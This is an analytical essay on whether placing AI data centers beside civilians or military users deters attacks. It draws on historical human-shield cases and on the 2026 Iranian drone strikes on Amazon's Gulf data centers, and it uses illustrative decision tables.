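China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces and civilian industry use each other's technology. It should make shared data centers more likely, but the evidence about particular buildings is poor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says a 2024 Chinese initiative includes plans for more than 300 data centers that "explicitly combine commercial and defense functions," but it cites no source. If the claim is true, China is mixing military and civilian computing on purpose, though the reason could be to save money or give the armed forces better computers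 rather than to shield the data centers from attack.

China's best-known siting program, "East Data, West Computing," moves computing away from the crowded coast. The government launched it in 2022 and designated eight national hubs. The western ones are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. Land is cheaper in much of the west, and wind and solar power are plentiful in the northwest. The government also wants to bring investment to poorer provinces. Work that can tolerate a delay is supposed to go to the western hubs, while data centers near the eastern cities handle work that needs a quick response.

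A government that wanted the people of Shanghai or Shenzhen to shield its AI compute would have little reason to pay for this program. But the west also has Chengdu and Chongqing, which are among the largest cities in China, and a data center built beside either would have millions of people living nearby.

In May 2025, the United States announced agreements for large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati plan is for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including one gigawatt for OpenAI. Brookings attributes the Gulf's appeal to cheap energy, permissive siting rules and money from government investment funds.

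Brookings also warns that if training clusters became concentrated overseas, the United States might take on more security commitments to defend them. A Gulf ruler could see that as a benefit, because an attack on the data centers would then risk drawing in the United States. But the commercial reasons are enough to explain the projects, and a ruler who also wanted this protection might prefer not to say so.

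### What decides where a data center goes?

For developers, speed often matters more than the price of land or electricity. According to Brookings, getting a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. Permits and environmental reviews add delays, and some states and counties have moved to temporarily ban new data centers. Developers therefore look for places where much of the work is already done. The Paducah site has power lines, water, fiber-optic cables and roads left from its years as an enrichment plant, and Rigzone quotes the partners as saying these significantly shorten the schedule.

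A company might reasonably accept expensive power beside a city if the site were ready a few months earlier, because the extra cost is small compared with that of the equipment, which loses value as better chips come out. Brookfield, the investment firm developing the Paducah campus, estimates that 70 percent of the $100 billion budget will go to chips and other equipment. If the campus drew its full 1.8 gigawatts all year, it would use about 15.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so an extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $158 million a year. Over five years, that comes to less than $800 million, or about 1 percent of the cost of the equipment.

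Network delay is a fairly weak reason to build an AI data center in a city. Signals in optical fiber travel about 125 miles per millisecond, so putting a data center 1,000 miles away adds at least 16 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice, although a trading firm would. An AI company may still build near a city because fiber lines meet there, or because its customers already keep their data nearby.

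Local opposition pushes the other way. Cook cites an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarizes a press report that officials are using federal land partly to overcome this opposition.

### Is any of it meant as a shield?

The Army's announcement about Fort Bliss and Dugway doesn't mention using soldiers or civilians to shield the data centers from attack. In it, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll calls AI a "strategic asset" and a "force multiplier," and other officials mention modernization, resilience and jobs. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) similarly reports that the Department of Energy chose three of its sites partly because they could host both data centers and power plants and make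 the grid more reliable.

Planners are unlikely to admit in a press release that they are using people as a shield, especially since the admission could create legal problems. The details of the Army's plans are better evidence. Its request for proposals at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg asked companies to assess local sentiment and any opposition to the project. The Army was treating the neighbors as people who might stop construction, which is some evidence that it didn't want them as a shield, though a planner could want neighbors and still worry about their complaints.

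The Army has also planned for the loss of outside power, which could follow an attack. According to Cook, sites on the nine bases must be able to restore power within an hour if the grid fails and keep it on for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to operate without outside supplies for at least three months. At Fort Bliss and Dugway, the developers would supply their own power and water. These measures protect a data center by making it less dependent on nearby towns, but that independence would also give attackers less reason to worry that hitting its power supply would cut off civilians.

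The secrecy around military cloud contracts is also hard to reconcile with a deliberate shield, because a government relying on a military tenant to deter attacks would want its rivals to know about the arrangement. OrangeSlices AI notes that the Pentagon delays publishing some contract details for up to 90 days for security reasons. Even then, the published details may include the company and the price but not the building.

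This makes a deliberate American shield unlikely at the Army sites, but doesn't rule one out. Classified plans could give other reasons, and officials might come to value the protection later, as Chinese experts did with their country's mixed missile forces. The motives behind China's military computing and the Gulf campuses are harder to judge from public evidence.

A data center's location isn't enough to tell us whether it was mixed with other sites on purpose. In a single announcement, the Army picked Fort Bliss, beside El Paso, and Dugway, in the Utah desert, and gave the same reasons for both. A suspicious rival might have concluded that the Army wanted cover if it had picked only Fort Bliss, and MAIM's supporters might have thought it was following their advice to build away from cities if it had picked only Dugway. Companies in Taiwan are putting new data centers in the south of the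 island, away from crowded Taipei. Vogt and Kollars say that shortages of power and space are pushing construction into new places across the region, so these companies may not be trying to avoid cities.

A government's choices after a warning would be better evidence of intent. If planners learned that a rival was likely to strike a site, and they refused to move the military work to an available site that was just as fast and cheap, that would suggest they wanted the protection of a mixed site. Publicizing the military tenants would suggest it more strongly.

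Governments sometimes publicly describe civilian industry as a shield. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the island's semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" that helped Taiwan protect itself from authoritarian regimes. She was referring to the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips, which a president can praise much more easily than having families live beside a target.

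## Have mixed sites been spared in past wars and crises?

Five cases since 1981 give some evidence of whether a shield would work, which speeches and building permits can't show. They are the foreigners Iraq held at strategic sites in 1990, a Baghdad bunker that American aircraft bombed in 1991, an Iraqi reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981, Serbian bridges where civilians gathered in 1999, and a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops have occupied since 2022. In each case, it matters whether someone deliberately mixed people with a target, whether the attacker held back, and what else might explain the attacker's choice.

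### Iraq's foreign captives

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and a week later it announced that thousands of foreigners could not leave. The CIA's *Putting Noncombatants at Risk* (2003) reports that by late October Iraq had moved at least 104 Americans and more than 700 other foreigners to between 30 and 70 sites, including dams, refineries and suspected weapons plants. Guards kept eight to ten captives at each site and moved them every three or four days. The mixing was deliberate, since Iraq publicly warned that it would send citizens of hostile countries to key installations to deter attacks.

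The American-led coalition did not attack while Iraq held the captives, but it was still assembling its forces. Saddam Hussein announced their release on December 6, 1990, and the air war began on January 17, 1991, so the shield was never tested. Murdoch (1995), in *The Persian Gulf Hostages*, argues that Saddam mainly wanted to divide the coalition and delay the war. The timing was wrong for preventing bombing, since he took the captives too early and released them just as an attack became likely.

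Sources disagree about whether the captives would have restrained the coalition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) claims that they had no effect on planning. But *Human Shields and the Gulf War* (de la Paz, 2023) uses newly available records to show that leaders planned special precautions and a rescue in Kuwait City, which would have put coalition troops at extra risk. Leaders had also accepted that some captives would die. They considered some sites too important to spare, and they often didn't know where the captives were.

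The archival evidence is more convincing because the Pentagon had good reason to deny that hostage-taking influences it. The hostages would probably have changed how the coalition fought and perhaps protected a few sites, but they would not have prevented the war.

De la Paz adds that American officials may have wanted to attack anyway to discourage others from copying Iraq. A rival might want to attack a data center in a city for the same reason. Sparing one that a government had clearly put there as cover would give other governments a reason to put theirs in cities too.

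### The Al Firdos bunker

Early on February 13, 1991, American stealth aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed 200 to 400 civilians, according to a chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Iraq called the building a bomb shelter. The Pentagon's report says Iraq had turned the shelter into a military command post, with camouflage, barbed wire and armed guards. Iraqi officials let selected civilians, apparently the families of officers who worked there, spend the night on the level above. The coalition didn't know about the civilians, and the Pentagon says the coalition might have waited for them to leave if it had known.

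The Pentagon treats this as deliberate shielding, which is doubtful because Iraq had not advertised that civilians were there, and an attacker can't hold back for people it doesn't know about. The officers may have just wanted their families in a strong building. Ten days later, the coalition bombed an intelligence headquarters where Iraq was holding American prisoners of war, apparently without knowing about them either.

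The deaths at Al Firdos affected later bombing. Arkin (1997) reports in *Baghdad* that Washington insisted on approving all targets in the city after the attack. His figures for stealth aircraft allow a rough comparison.

| Period | Bombs dropped on Baghdad | Bombs per day | Targets attacked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 to February 13 | 160 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| February 14 to 28 | 84 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

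The aircraft dropped bombs at almost the same rate but attacked far fewer targets. They dropped 21 bombs on a single airfield in one night, and another 21 on the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party on the last day of the war.

Al Firdos was only part of the reason for the change. More than a week earlier, General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, had decided that attacking Baghdad's bridges was not worth the risk. On February 26, pilots set out to make 35 strikes on the city but dropped no bombs, probably because of bad weather. Still, Washington's new control over targets gave Baghdad some protection that it had lacked when the bunker was bombed.

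### Striking before the shield is in place

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, about 11 miles southeast of Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) says that Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make atomic bombs and expected it to start running in early July or early September. According to the letter, no Israeli government could contemplate bombing the reactor once it was running, because radioactive fallout would spread over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of residents.

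Israel also chose a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site to have the day off. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) says most of them did. The government claimed the raid hurt no foreign experts, but *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid* (Israel Hayom, 2021) says it reportedly killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

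There is little sign that Iraq put the reactor near Baghdad as a shield, but the city's people would have become one once the reactor was running, so Israel attacked before then. This explanation for the timing predates the raid. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* describes nearly a year of earlier talks that left the American ambassador with "no doubt" that Israel would destroy the reactor before it became operational.

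Israel could have had other reasons to strike when it did. A running reactor would have brought Iraq closer to having plutonium for a bomb, and Israel had an election on June 30. Israel's claim that it would never have bombed a running reactor also can't be checked.

Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant has been through war both before and after it began operating. Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished plant in the 1980s. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a projectile struck the grounds of the working plant while about 480 Russians were there, according to AP's *What to know about Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026). Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the damage appeared minor. In July he said the agency had not confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to the Russian state outlet RT (2026). The danger of fallout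 may have protected Bushehr, but so may the presence of Russian staff or a judgment that the plant mattered little to Iran's ability to build a bomb.

Osirak suggests that if a rival expects a shield, the shield can provoke the strike it is supposed to prevent. In the earlier model of the attacker's decision, a rival that valued stopping the project at 100 gained a net 30 by striking the remote site and had no reason to strike the mixed one. Suppose the project also has a 25 percent chance of failing by itself within a year. If it failed, the rival would get the full 100 without striking.

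| What happens to the site | Value of striking now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| It stays exposed | 30 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5 |
| It becomes mixed within the year | 30 | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 = 25 |

With these invented numbers, if the site will stay exposed, the rival does better to wait and see whether the project fails. If the site will soon be mixed, the coming shield causes the rival to attack this year, because it would prevent a strike next year.

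The pressure to strike early might be weaker for a data center than for a reactor, because a data center has no single start date. Military tenants arrive over months, and hospitals take time to become dependent on a service. But a rival can watch the construction by satellite, and contracts or press releases may announce who will use the site. A state that wanted to shield a data center would be safer if it established these military and hospital ties before a rival thought the site worth attacking.

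Israel timed the raid carefully, which kept deaths low but didn't prevent a diplomatic backlash. According to the Wilson Center, the United States suspended delivery of six fighter aircraft to Israel and voted for a United Nations resolution condemning the raid. Much of the condemnation was about the attack itself. An attacker would face that even after striking a remote site, so a shield adds less to the backlash than the total outcry might suggest.

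### Crowds on the Serbian bridges

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March 24 to June 10, 1999, to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo. In April, civilians began gathering on bridges in Belgrade and Novi Sad, some wearing paper targets, and musicians gave concerts there. The gatherings were a deliberate shield. State media encouraged them, but many people seem to have come willingly.

NATO had destroyed all three of Novi Sad's bridges over the Danube by the end of April, attacking mostly at night. The main bridges in Belgrade survived the war. The crowds on them may have helped, but the alliance also needed its members to agree on sensitive targets, and France objected to bombing the capital's bridges. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for their survival. French leaders were worried about civilian harm in Belgrade generally, so they might have objected even without the crowds.

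NATO's attacks on other bridges killed civilians who were not acting as shields. On April 12, missiles hit a passenger train crossing a bridge at Grdelica and killed at least ten people. On Sunday, May 30, NATO attacked a bridge at Varvarin in the daytime, when the town was busy, and killed about ten more. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, later said that after civilians had died in a bridge attack, his crews could strike bridges only between ten at night and four in the morning. This restriction let NATO keep destroying bridges while killing fewer people.

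A similar rule would do less to protect people living beside a data center, because most of them are at home late at night, when bridges are nearly empty. It would work better at a campus surrounded by offices, or with a warning that gave people time to leave.

### Russian forces at Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant on March 3 and 4, 2022, and it has generated no electricity since September 11 of that year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026). Russia says its soldiers protect the plant. Videos from August 2022 showed military trucks inside its turbine halls, and Ukraine has accused Russia of choosing to fire from around the plant because Ukrainian forces couldn't safely fire back. Fenbert (2023), in *IAEA*, reports that agency monitors heard rockets near the plant and that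 Russia denied them full access. Russia has probably used the reactors as cover, though it also wanted the plant for other reasons, including its electricity.

Ukraine has held back to some extent at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In July 2022, it attacked Russian troops camped near the reactors with small drones, which were less dangerous than heavy artillery would have been, and said it had killed three and wounded twelve. Each side has repeatedly accused the other of attacking the plant since then, and outsiders often can't tell who is right.

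Ukraine has strong reasons for restraint that a foreign attacker wouldn't have. The plant is Ukrainian property, many of its workers are Ukrainian, and fallout could poison Ukrainian land. Because these hostages are Ukraine's own, the case is weak evidence of whether a government would hold back to spare a rival's citizens.

The fighting has damaged the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's power supply more than its reactors. All six reactors are shut down, but the plant still needs electricity to cool its fuel. On November 25, 2026, it lost its last working outside power line and switched to emergency generators for the 28th time in the war, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Five days earlier, shelling had destroyed a backup transformer that crews had repaired during a local ceasefire, according to UA.News' *A transformer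 was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*.

These outages show how easily a war can cut power to a building that both sides have reasons to spare. They don't show that Ukraine found a way around the shield. Ukraine's nuclear company blamed Russian shelling for the November 25 outage, according to UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026), and a short circuit about 60 miles away caused one in 2023. But an attacker who wanted to stop a data center in a city could look for a substation outside the city.

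### Would voters restrain an attacker?

Officials limited the bombing of Baghdad although the American public hadn't demanded it. Polls that week found that most Americans considered the Al Firdos bunker a legitimate target, and support for the war held up. Leaders may therefore hold back because they fear a public reaction, even if none follows.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the survey behind Reiter and Poast's point about revenge, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how willing Americans were to bomb a city to end a war. In 2015 they asked people to imagine that Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and that the United States had invaded and become stuck. The president could order a march on Tehran, in which another 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. The researchers randomly varied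 the kind of bombing and the number of people it would kill.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the march on Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |

Support for the nuclear attack fell by only about eight percentage points when it would kill twenty times as many civilians. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of either nuclear attack if the president ordered it, including some who had preferred the invasion.

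Later studies found such support less firm than it looks. In *Still Taboo?*, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that Americans were less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading vivid descriptions of what the weapons do to people. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional bombing question for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). Most of their respondents believed that deliberately targeting civilians was wrong, and support fell when the survey raised legal and ethical questions first.

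These results fit Johns and Davies's finding that support for strikes falls as civilian deaths rise. Johns and Davies's scenarios didn't ask people to choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of thousands of their own country's soldiers, as Sagan and Valentino's did. People may dislike killing civilians and still accept it when they think the alternative is worse for their own side.

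A strike on a data center would probably kill far fewer people than the imagined attacks on Mashhad, and the deaths would be a side effect. Both should make voters more tolerant of the strike. But it would not obviously save any soldiers' lives, so a government would have to persuade voters that a rival's AI project was a serious threat. If voters stayed skeptical, pictures of dead families might turn them against the government, and leaders who foresaw this could be reluctant to strike.

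### Why the record is hard to read

A government that decides against an attack has little reason to announce it. Its planners may have crossed a site off a target list because of the people nearby, and historians may never see that list. But a strike that kills hundreds of civilians becomes famous. Studying well-documented cases can therefore make shields look less effective than they are.

States also tend to use shields when they already expect an attack, so mixed sites could be struck more often than other sites even if mixing halved the chance of a strike on any given site.

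| Sites | Mixed | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| In danger | 80 sites × 20% = 16 strikes | 10 sites × 40% = 4 strikes |
| Not in danger | 20 sites × 1% = 0.2 strikes | 90 sites × 2% = 1.8 strikes |
| All 200 sites | 16.2 strikes on 100 sites | 5.8 strikes on 100 sites |

In this invented example, mixing prevents half of the attacks, but attackers still hit mixed sites almost three times as often as unmixed ones. An analyst who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that mixing attracts attacks.

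A site's survival does not by itself show that a shield protected it. In November 1997, hundreds of Iraqi families stayed at about 80 palaces and industrial sites during a dispute over weapons inspections. No attack followed, but the CIA notes that Iraq let inspectors into several suspect sites the next month, which removed much of the reason to attack.

An attacker may also hold back because a target is hardly worth hitting. In 1991, Iraq parked two fighter jets beside the ancient temple at Ur, and the coalition did not attack them. The coalition's commander wanted to protect the temple, but according to the Pentagon's report, he also reasoned that the jets were useless without a runway or servicing equipment.

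A fair test would compare mixed and separate sites that were otherwise similar and faced similar threats. These five cases don't allow that comparison, so they are better evidence of how attackers adapt to a shield than of how often shields work.

### Would an attacker treat a data center the same way?

In central Baghdad, the coalition used only Tomahawk cruise missiles and stealth aircraft with laser-guided bombs, partly because air defenses made the city too dangerous for other planes. According to Arkin, these weapons did little damage to surrounding areas. Accurate weapons with small warheads, aimed at a data center's transformers or cooling equipment, might spare neighbors a few hundred yards away and so weaken the shield. Apartments built above the servers would be much harder to avoid hitting.

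Precise weapons can't protect civilians inside the building they hit, or hospitals that depend on it. Nobody can see from the air that a building holds a hospital's data. After Al Firdos, a careful government might assume that a building holds civilians unless it has evidence that they are absent, while a less careful one would attack unless somebody had told it that civilians were there.

Iraq's leaders used civilian surroundings more safely by emptying their ministries before the bombing and moving into ordinary buildings, including the Ministry of Youth. Saddam gave a television interview from a modest house in a residential neighborhood. Arkin found no concrete evidence that any leadership building in Baghdad was in use when the coalition hit it. The officials were protected mostly because the coalition didn't know where they were. A government could hide a small military computing system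 in the same way, but not a cluster that uses as much power as a city.

Restraint like that shown after Al Firdos would also help a data center less than it helped Baghdad. The coalition was fighting a six-week air war with dozens of targets in the city, so caution after one disaster could protect other targets. A rival trying to stop a single training run might need only one strike, and any restraint afterward would protect other data centers, including those of states that had put nobody at risk.

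Promising restraint can also encourage more mixing. According to the Pentagon's report, Iraq moved more military equipment into populated areas when the coalition announced it would not attack them. The Pentagon was defending its own conduct, but Iraq did have an incentive to do this. If a government announced that it would never strike a data center in a city, its rivals would have a good reason to build theirs in cities.

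## What did the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers show?

Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, while firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites an industry group that called the data center strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. The data centers served banks, shops and delivery companies, and Iran said it attacked them because they also served the American military.

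### The damage

Amazon's first notice said only that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The notice, as quoted by 404 Media, put the time at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which is late afternoon in Dubai, but *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the drones came before sunrise. The next day, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) reproduces that statement.

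Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds it unclear whether the drone in Bahrain missed the data center or hit a different target nearby. If it hit a different target, being near that target endangered the data center instead of protecting it.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones" with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Three large Emirati banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* called the disruption localized and limited, which was true for Amazon's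 customers worldwide but less so for people in the UAE who couldn't open their banking apps.

*Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) reported more disruption in Bahrain in late March. In April, the loss of a second zone took the whole cloud region there offline. The Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces behind the attacks, had claimed it hit an Amazon building in Bahrain, and Bahrain's Interior Ministry had reported a fire at a company's facility, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

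On July 21 the Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and neither Amazon nor either government had confirmed it. Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months, so the outage was not evidence for the claim.

On September 15, Amazon said that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers had moved their work out of Bahrain before the second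 zone failed, as Amazon had advised since March.

The strikes provide evidence about dispersal and spare capacity as alternatives to a shield. Customers with copies in another region fared much better than those who relied on a second zone in the same region. Amazon's zones within a region are no more than 60 miles apart, so an attacker that can reach one can usually reach them all.

### Iran's stated reasons

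Iranian state television said the Guard had attacked the data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, though it's unclear how an attack would do that. According to Tom's Hardware, the Guard also said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment.

Nobody has publicly established that claim. American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on American bases, and Just Security says it knows of no exception for these sites. The Intercept reports that Amazon has separate cloud regions for the Pentagon at undisclosed locations. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 stays in the United States, but that the strikes might have affected "contractor and non-operational data."

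Some military use is still possible. The armed forces of a Gulf state could have been customers, and Just Security notes that armies often want computing close to the fighting to reduce delay. If American forces did use the sites, they more likely ran AI tools there than stored data, according to Just Security.

RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States used the data centers for military work, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs. The work can also move between buildings. Iran apparently attacked because it suspected the buildings had military tenants, or at least gave that as its reason.

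Iran soon published lists of further targets. On March 11 Tasnim, a semi-official news agency, named dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure," including Microsoft and Google data centers. According to Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society, the Guard warned on March 31 that 18 companies were "legitimate targets" for their suspected support of American intelligence operations. TechSpot (2026) names 14 of them, including Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, but also Tesla and Boeing, which are not cloud providers. The Emirati AI company G42 was also on the list.

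The March 31 list names companies rather than buildings. A company that does all its Pentagon work in Virginia could therefore be targeted in Dubai for that work. Separating military from civilian computing wouldn't protect the company from an enemy that holds all of it responsible.

Iran's later threats and claims also gave reasons that had little to do with what any one building was used for.

| When | Threat or claimed attack | Iran's stated reason |
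|---|---|---|
| April | Threat to destroy Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi | Retaliation if the United States damages Iran's power system |
| July | Claimed missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain | Retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant |
| October | Threat to punish Gulf governments, funds and firms that support certain AI companies | The companies' help with "invasions" |
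| November | Threat to American-linked data centers across the Gulf | Economic harm to the United States if it resumes the war |

Tom's Hardware reported the April threat, and TechSpot reported the July claim. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, made the October threat and announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to enforce it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) attributes the November threat to Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

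The involvement of American companies is the most consistent link between these threats. If military tenants had been Iran's main concern, it would have had little reason to single out Stargate UAE, which was still under construction.

### Did the civilian users protect anything?

Civilian dependence on the data centers clearly failed to prevent the strikes. Iran almost certainly knew that a big commercial cloud served banks and shops, and it attacked anyway. But civilian dependence is only one kind of tie, and conditions in this war were bad for any such shield.

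RUSI suggests that Iran may have had any or all of three motives: to impose costs on Gulf states by scaring off investors, to damage or learn about military systems, and to disrupt ordinary life so that people felt the war. For the first and third motives, the presence of banks and delivery apps made the data centers more attractive targets.

The earlier model of the attacker's decision assumed that the attacker would rather avoid civilian harm, so H, the weight it gives that harm, was never negative. An attacker that wants disruption has a negative H. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of destroying military work worth 30 to the attacker. The war has already begun, so one more strike adds nothing to the risk of a wider conflict.

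| The attacker's view of the outage | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would rather avoid it, H = 20 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 | No strike |
| It doesn't care, H = 0 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | Strike |
| It wants it, H = −20 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 | Strike |

An attacker that wants the outage would strike even if the building held no military work, since a gain of zero still exceeds a cost of −10. Connecting more hospitals and banks to the building would make it a better target for such an attacker. A government that relies on civilian dependence for protection is therefore assuming that its enemy does not want the outage and is reluctant to harm civilians.

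The shield also weakened as the war went on. Amazon was right to tell its customers to leave, but every bank that moved its work abroad reduced the civilian harm that Iran had to consider. Most of the customers had gone by the time Bahrain's second zone failed. TechSpot reports that the Guard warned employees of American companies to evacuate their workplaces, which could also have reduced the number of people at risk.

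It is hard to tell from the strikes how many attacks civilian users might have prevented. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centers, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian report of a CNN analysis. Iran launched some 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Apart from Amazon's sites, the only data center reported hit was Oracle's in Dubai. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* mentions that hit, but EnterpriseAM's later account does not. Iran may have spared some of the others because of their civilian users, or it may have preferred to use its drones on other targets.

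### Did military ties attract the strikes?

The opposing argument, that military tenants attract attacks, fits the Guard's explanation. It doesn't follow that the explanation was sincere. A government that has just cut off millions of people's banking apps has good reason to call the target military, whatever it wanted from the strike. (Whether the law would accept that reason is a separate matter.)

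Mixing makes it easier for an attacker to explain a strike, and even an insincere explanation is useful. The Pentagon's contracts with Amazon were public but the locations of its data mostly weren't, so Iran could make an accusation about where the data was, and Amazon declined to discuss it. In November the Iranian news agency Mehr argued that a data center serving both the economy and military aims loses its immunity as a civilian facility. It also noted that Stargate UAE is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

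The case is also awkward for supporters of separation. If American rules worked as intended, the sites Iran hit were already separate from American military computing, and the separation didn't protect them. Supporters can reply that they recommend separation others can see, and that Iran had no way to check. That reply is fair, but it only holds if Iran would have wanted to check. Its choice of companies as targets suggests that it might not have.

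### How far the case applies to AI training sites

The strikes hit ordinary cloud data centers, none of which is known to have been placed there as a shield or used to train a frontier model. Iran wasn't trying to stop an American superintelligence. Under MAIM, a rival would be trying to stop a specific AI project, and would value that far more than Iran could have valued an outage at some banks. The presence of civilian users didn't deter Iran, and it would probably deter that rival even less.

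Iran was already in a wider conflict when it struck the Gulf data centers, but a rival considering a first strike in peacetime would still be afraid of starting one. The Gulf attacks therefore can't show how China, for example, would treat a data center in an American city while the two countries were at peace.

The strikes showed that cheap drones can shut down a data center. Iran used Shahed drones, and much of the damage came from fire, lost power and the water used to put out the fires. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects such attacks to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI becomes more important (Fortune, 2026). Before the war, he had criticized American companies for building AI data centers in the Gulf, so the strikes supported a view he already held.

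### What happened to the Gulf's AI projects?

EnterpriseAM reported in late October that more than $100 billion of large AI projects were going ahead without broad work stoppages, despite intermittent fighting and sharply higher insurance costs. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, was due to deliver 200 megawatts by the end of the year. Microsoft said in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Iran meant to make investors hesitate but did not succeed.

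That may be too confident. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international data center developers had become more cautious about new investment in the region, and most of the big American companies wouldn't discuss plans beyond their existing commitments. The Wall Street Journal article reported that OpenAI had not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi. The unsigned lease is weak evidence by itself, since it could reflect ordinary bargaining, and OpenAI says the project is making good progress. Finishing a half-built campus also shows less confidence than starting a new one.

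The design of the Abu Dhabi campus may change more than its funding. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes discussions about replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and adding interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They might also put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it is, with some extra protection. Six anonymous sources described the revisions, which weren't final, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

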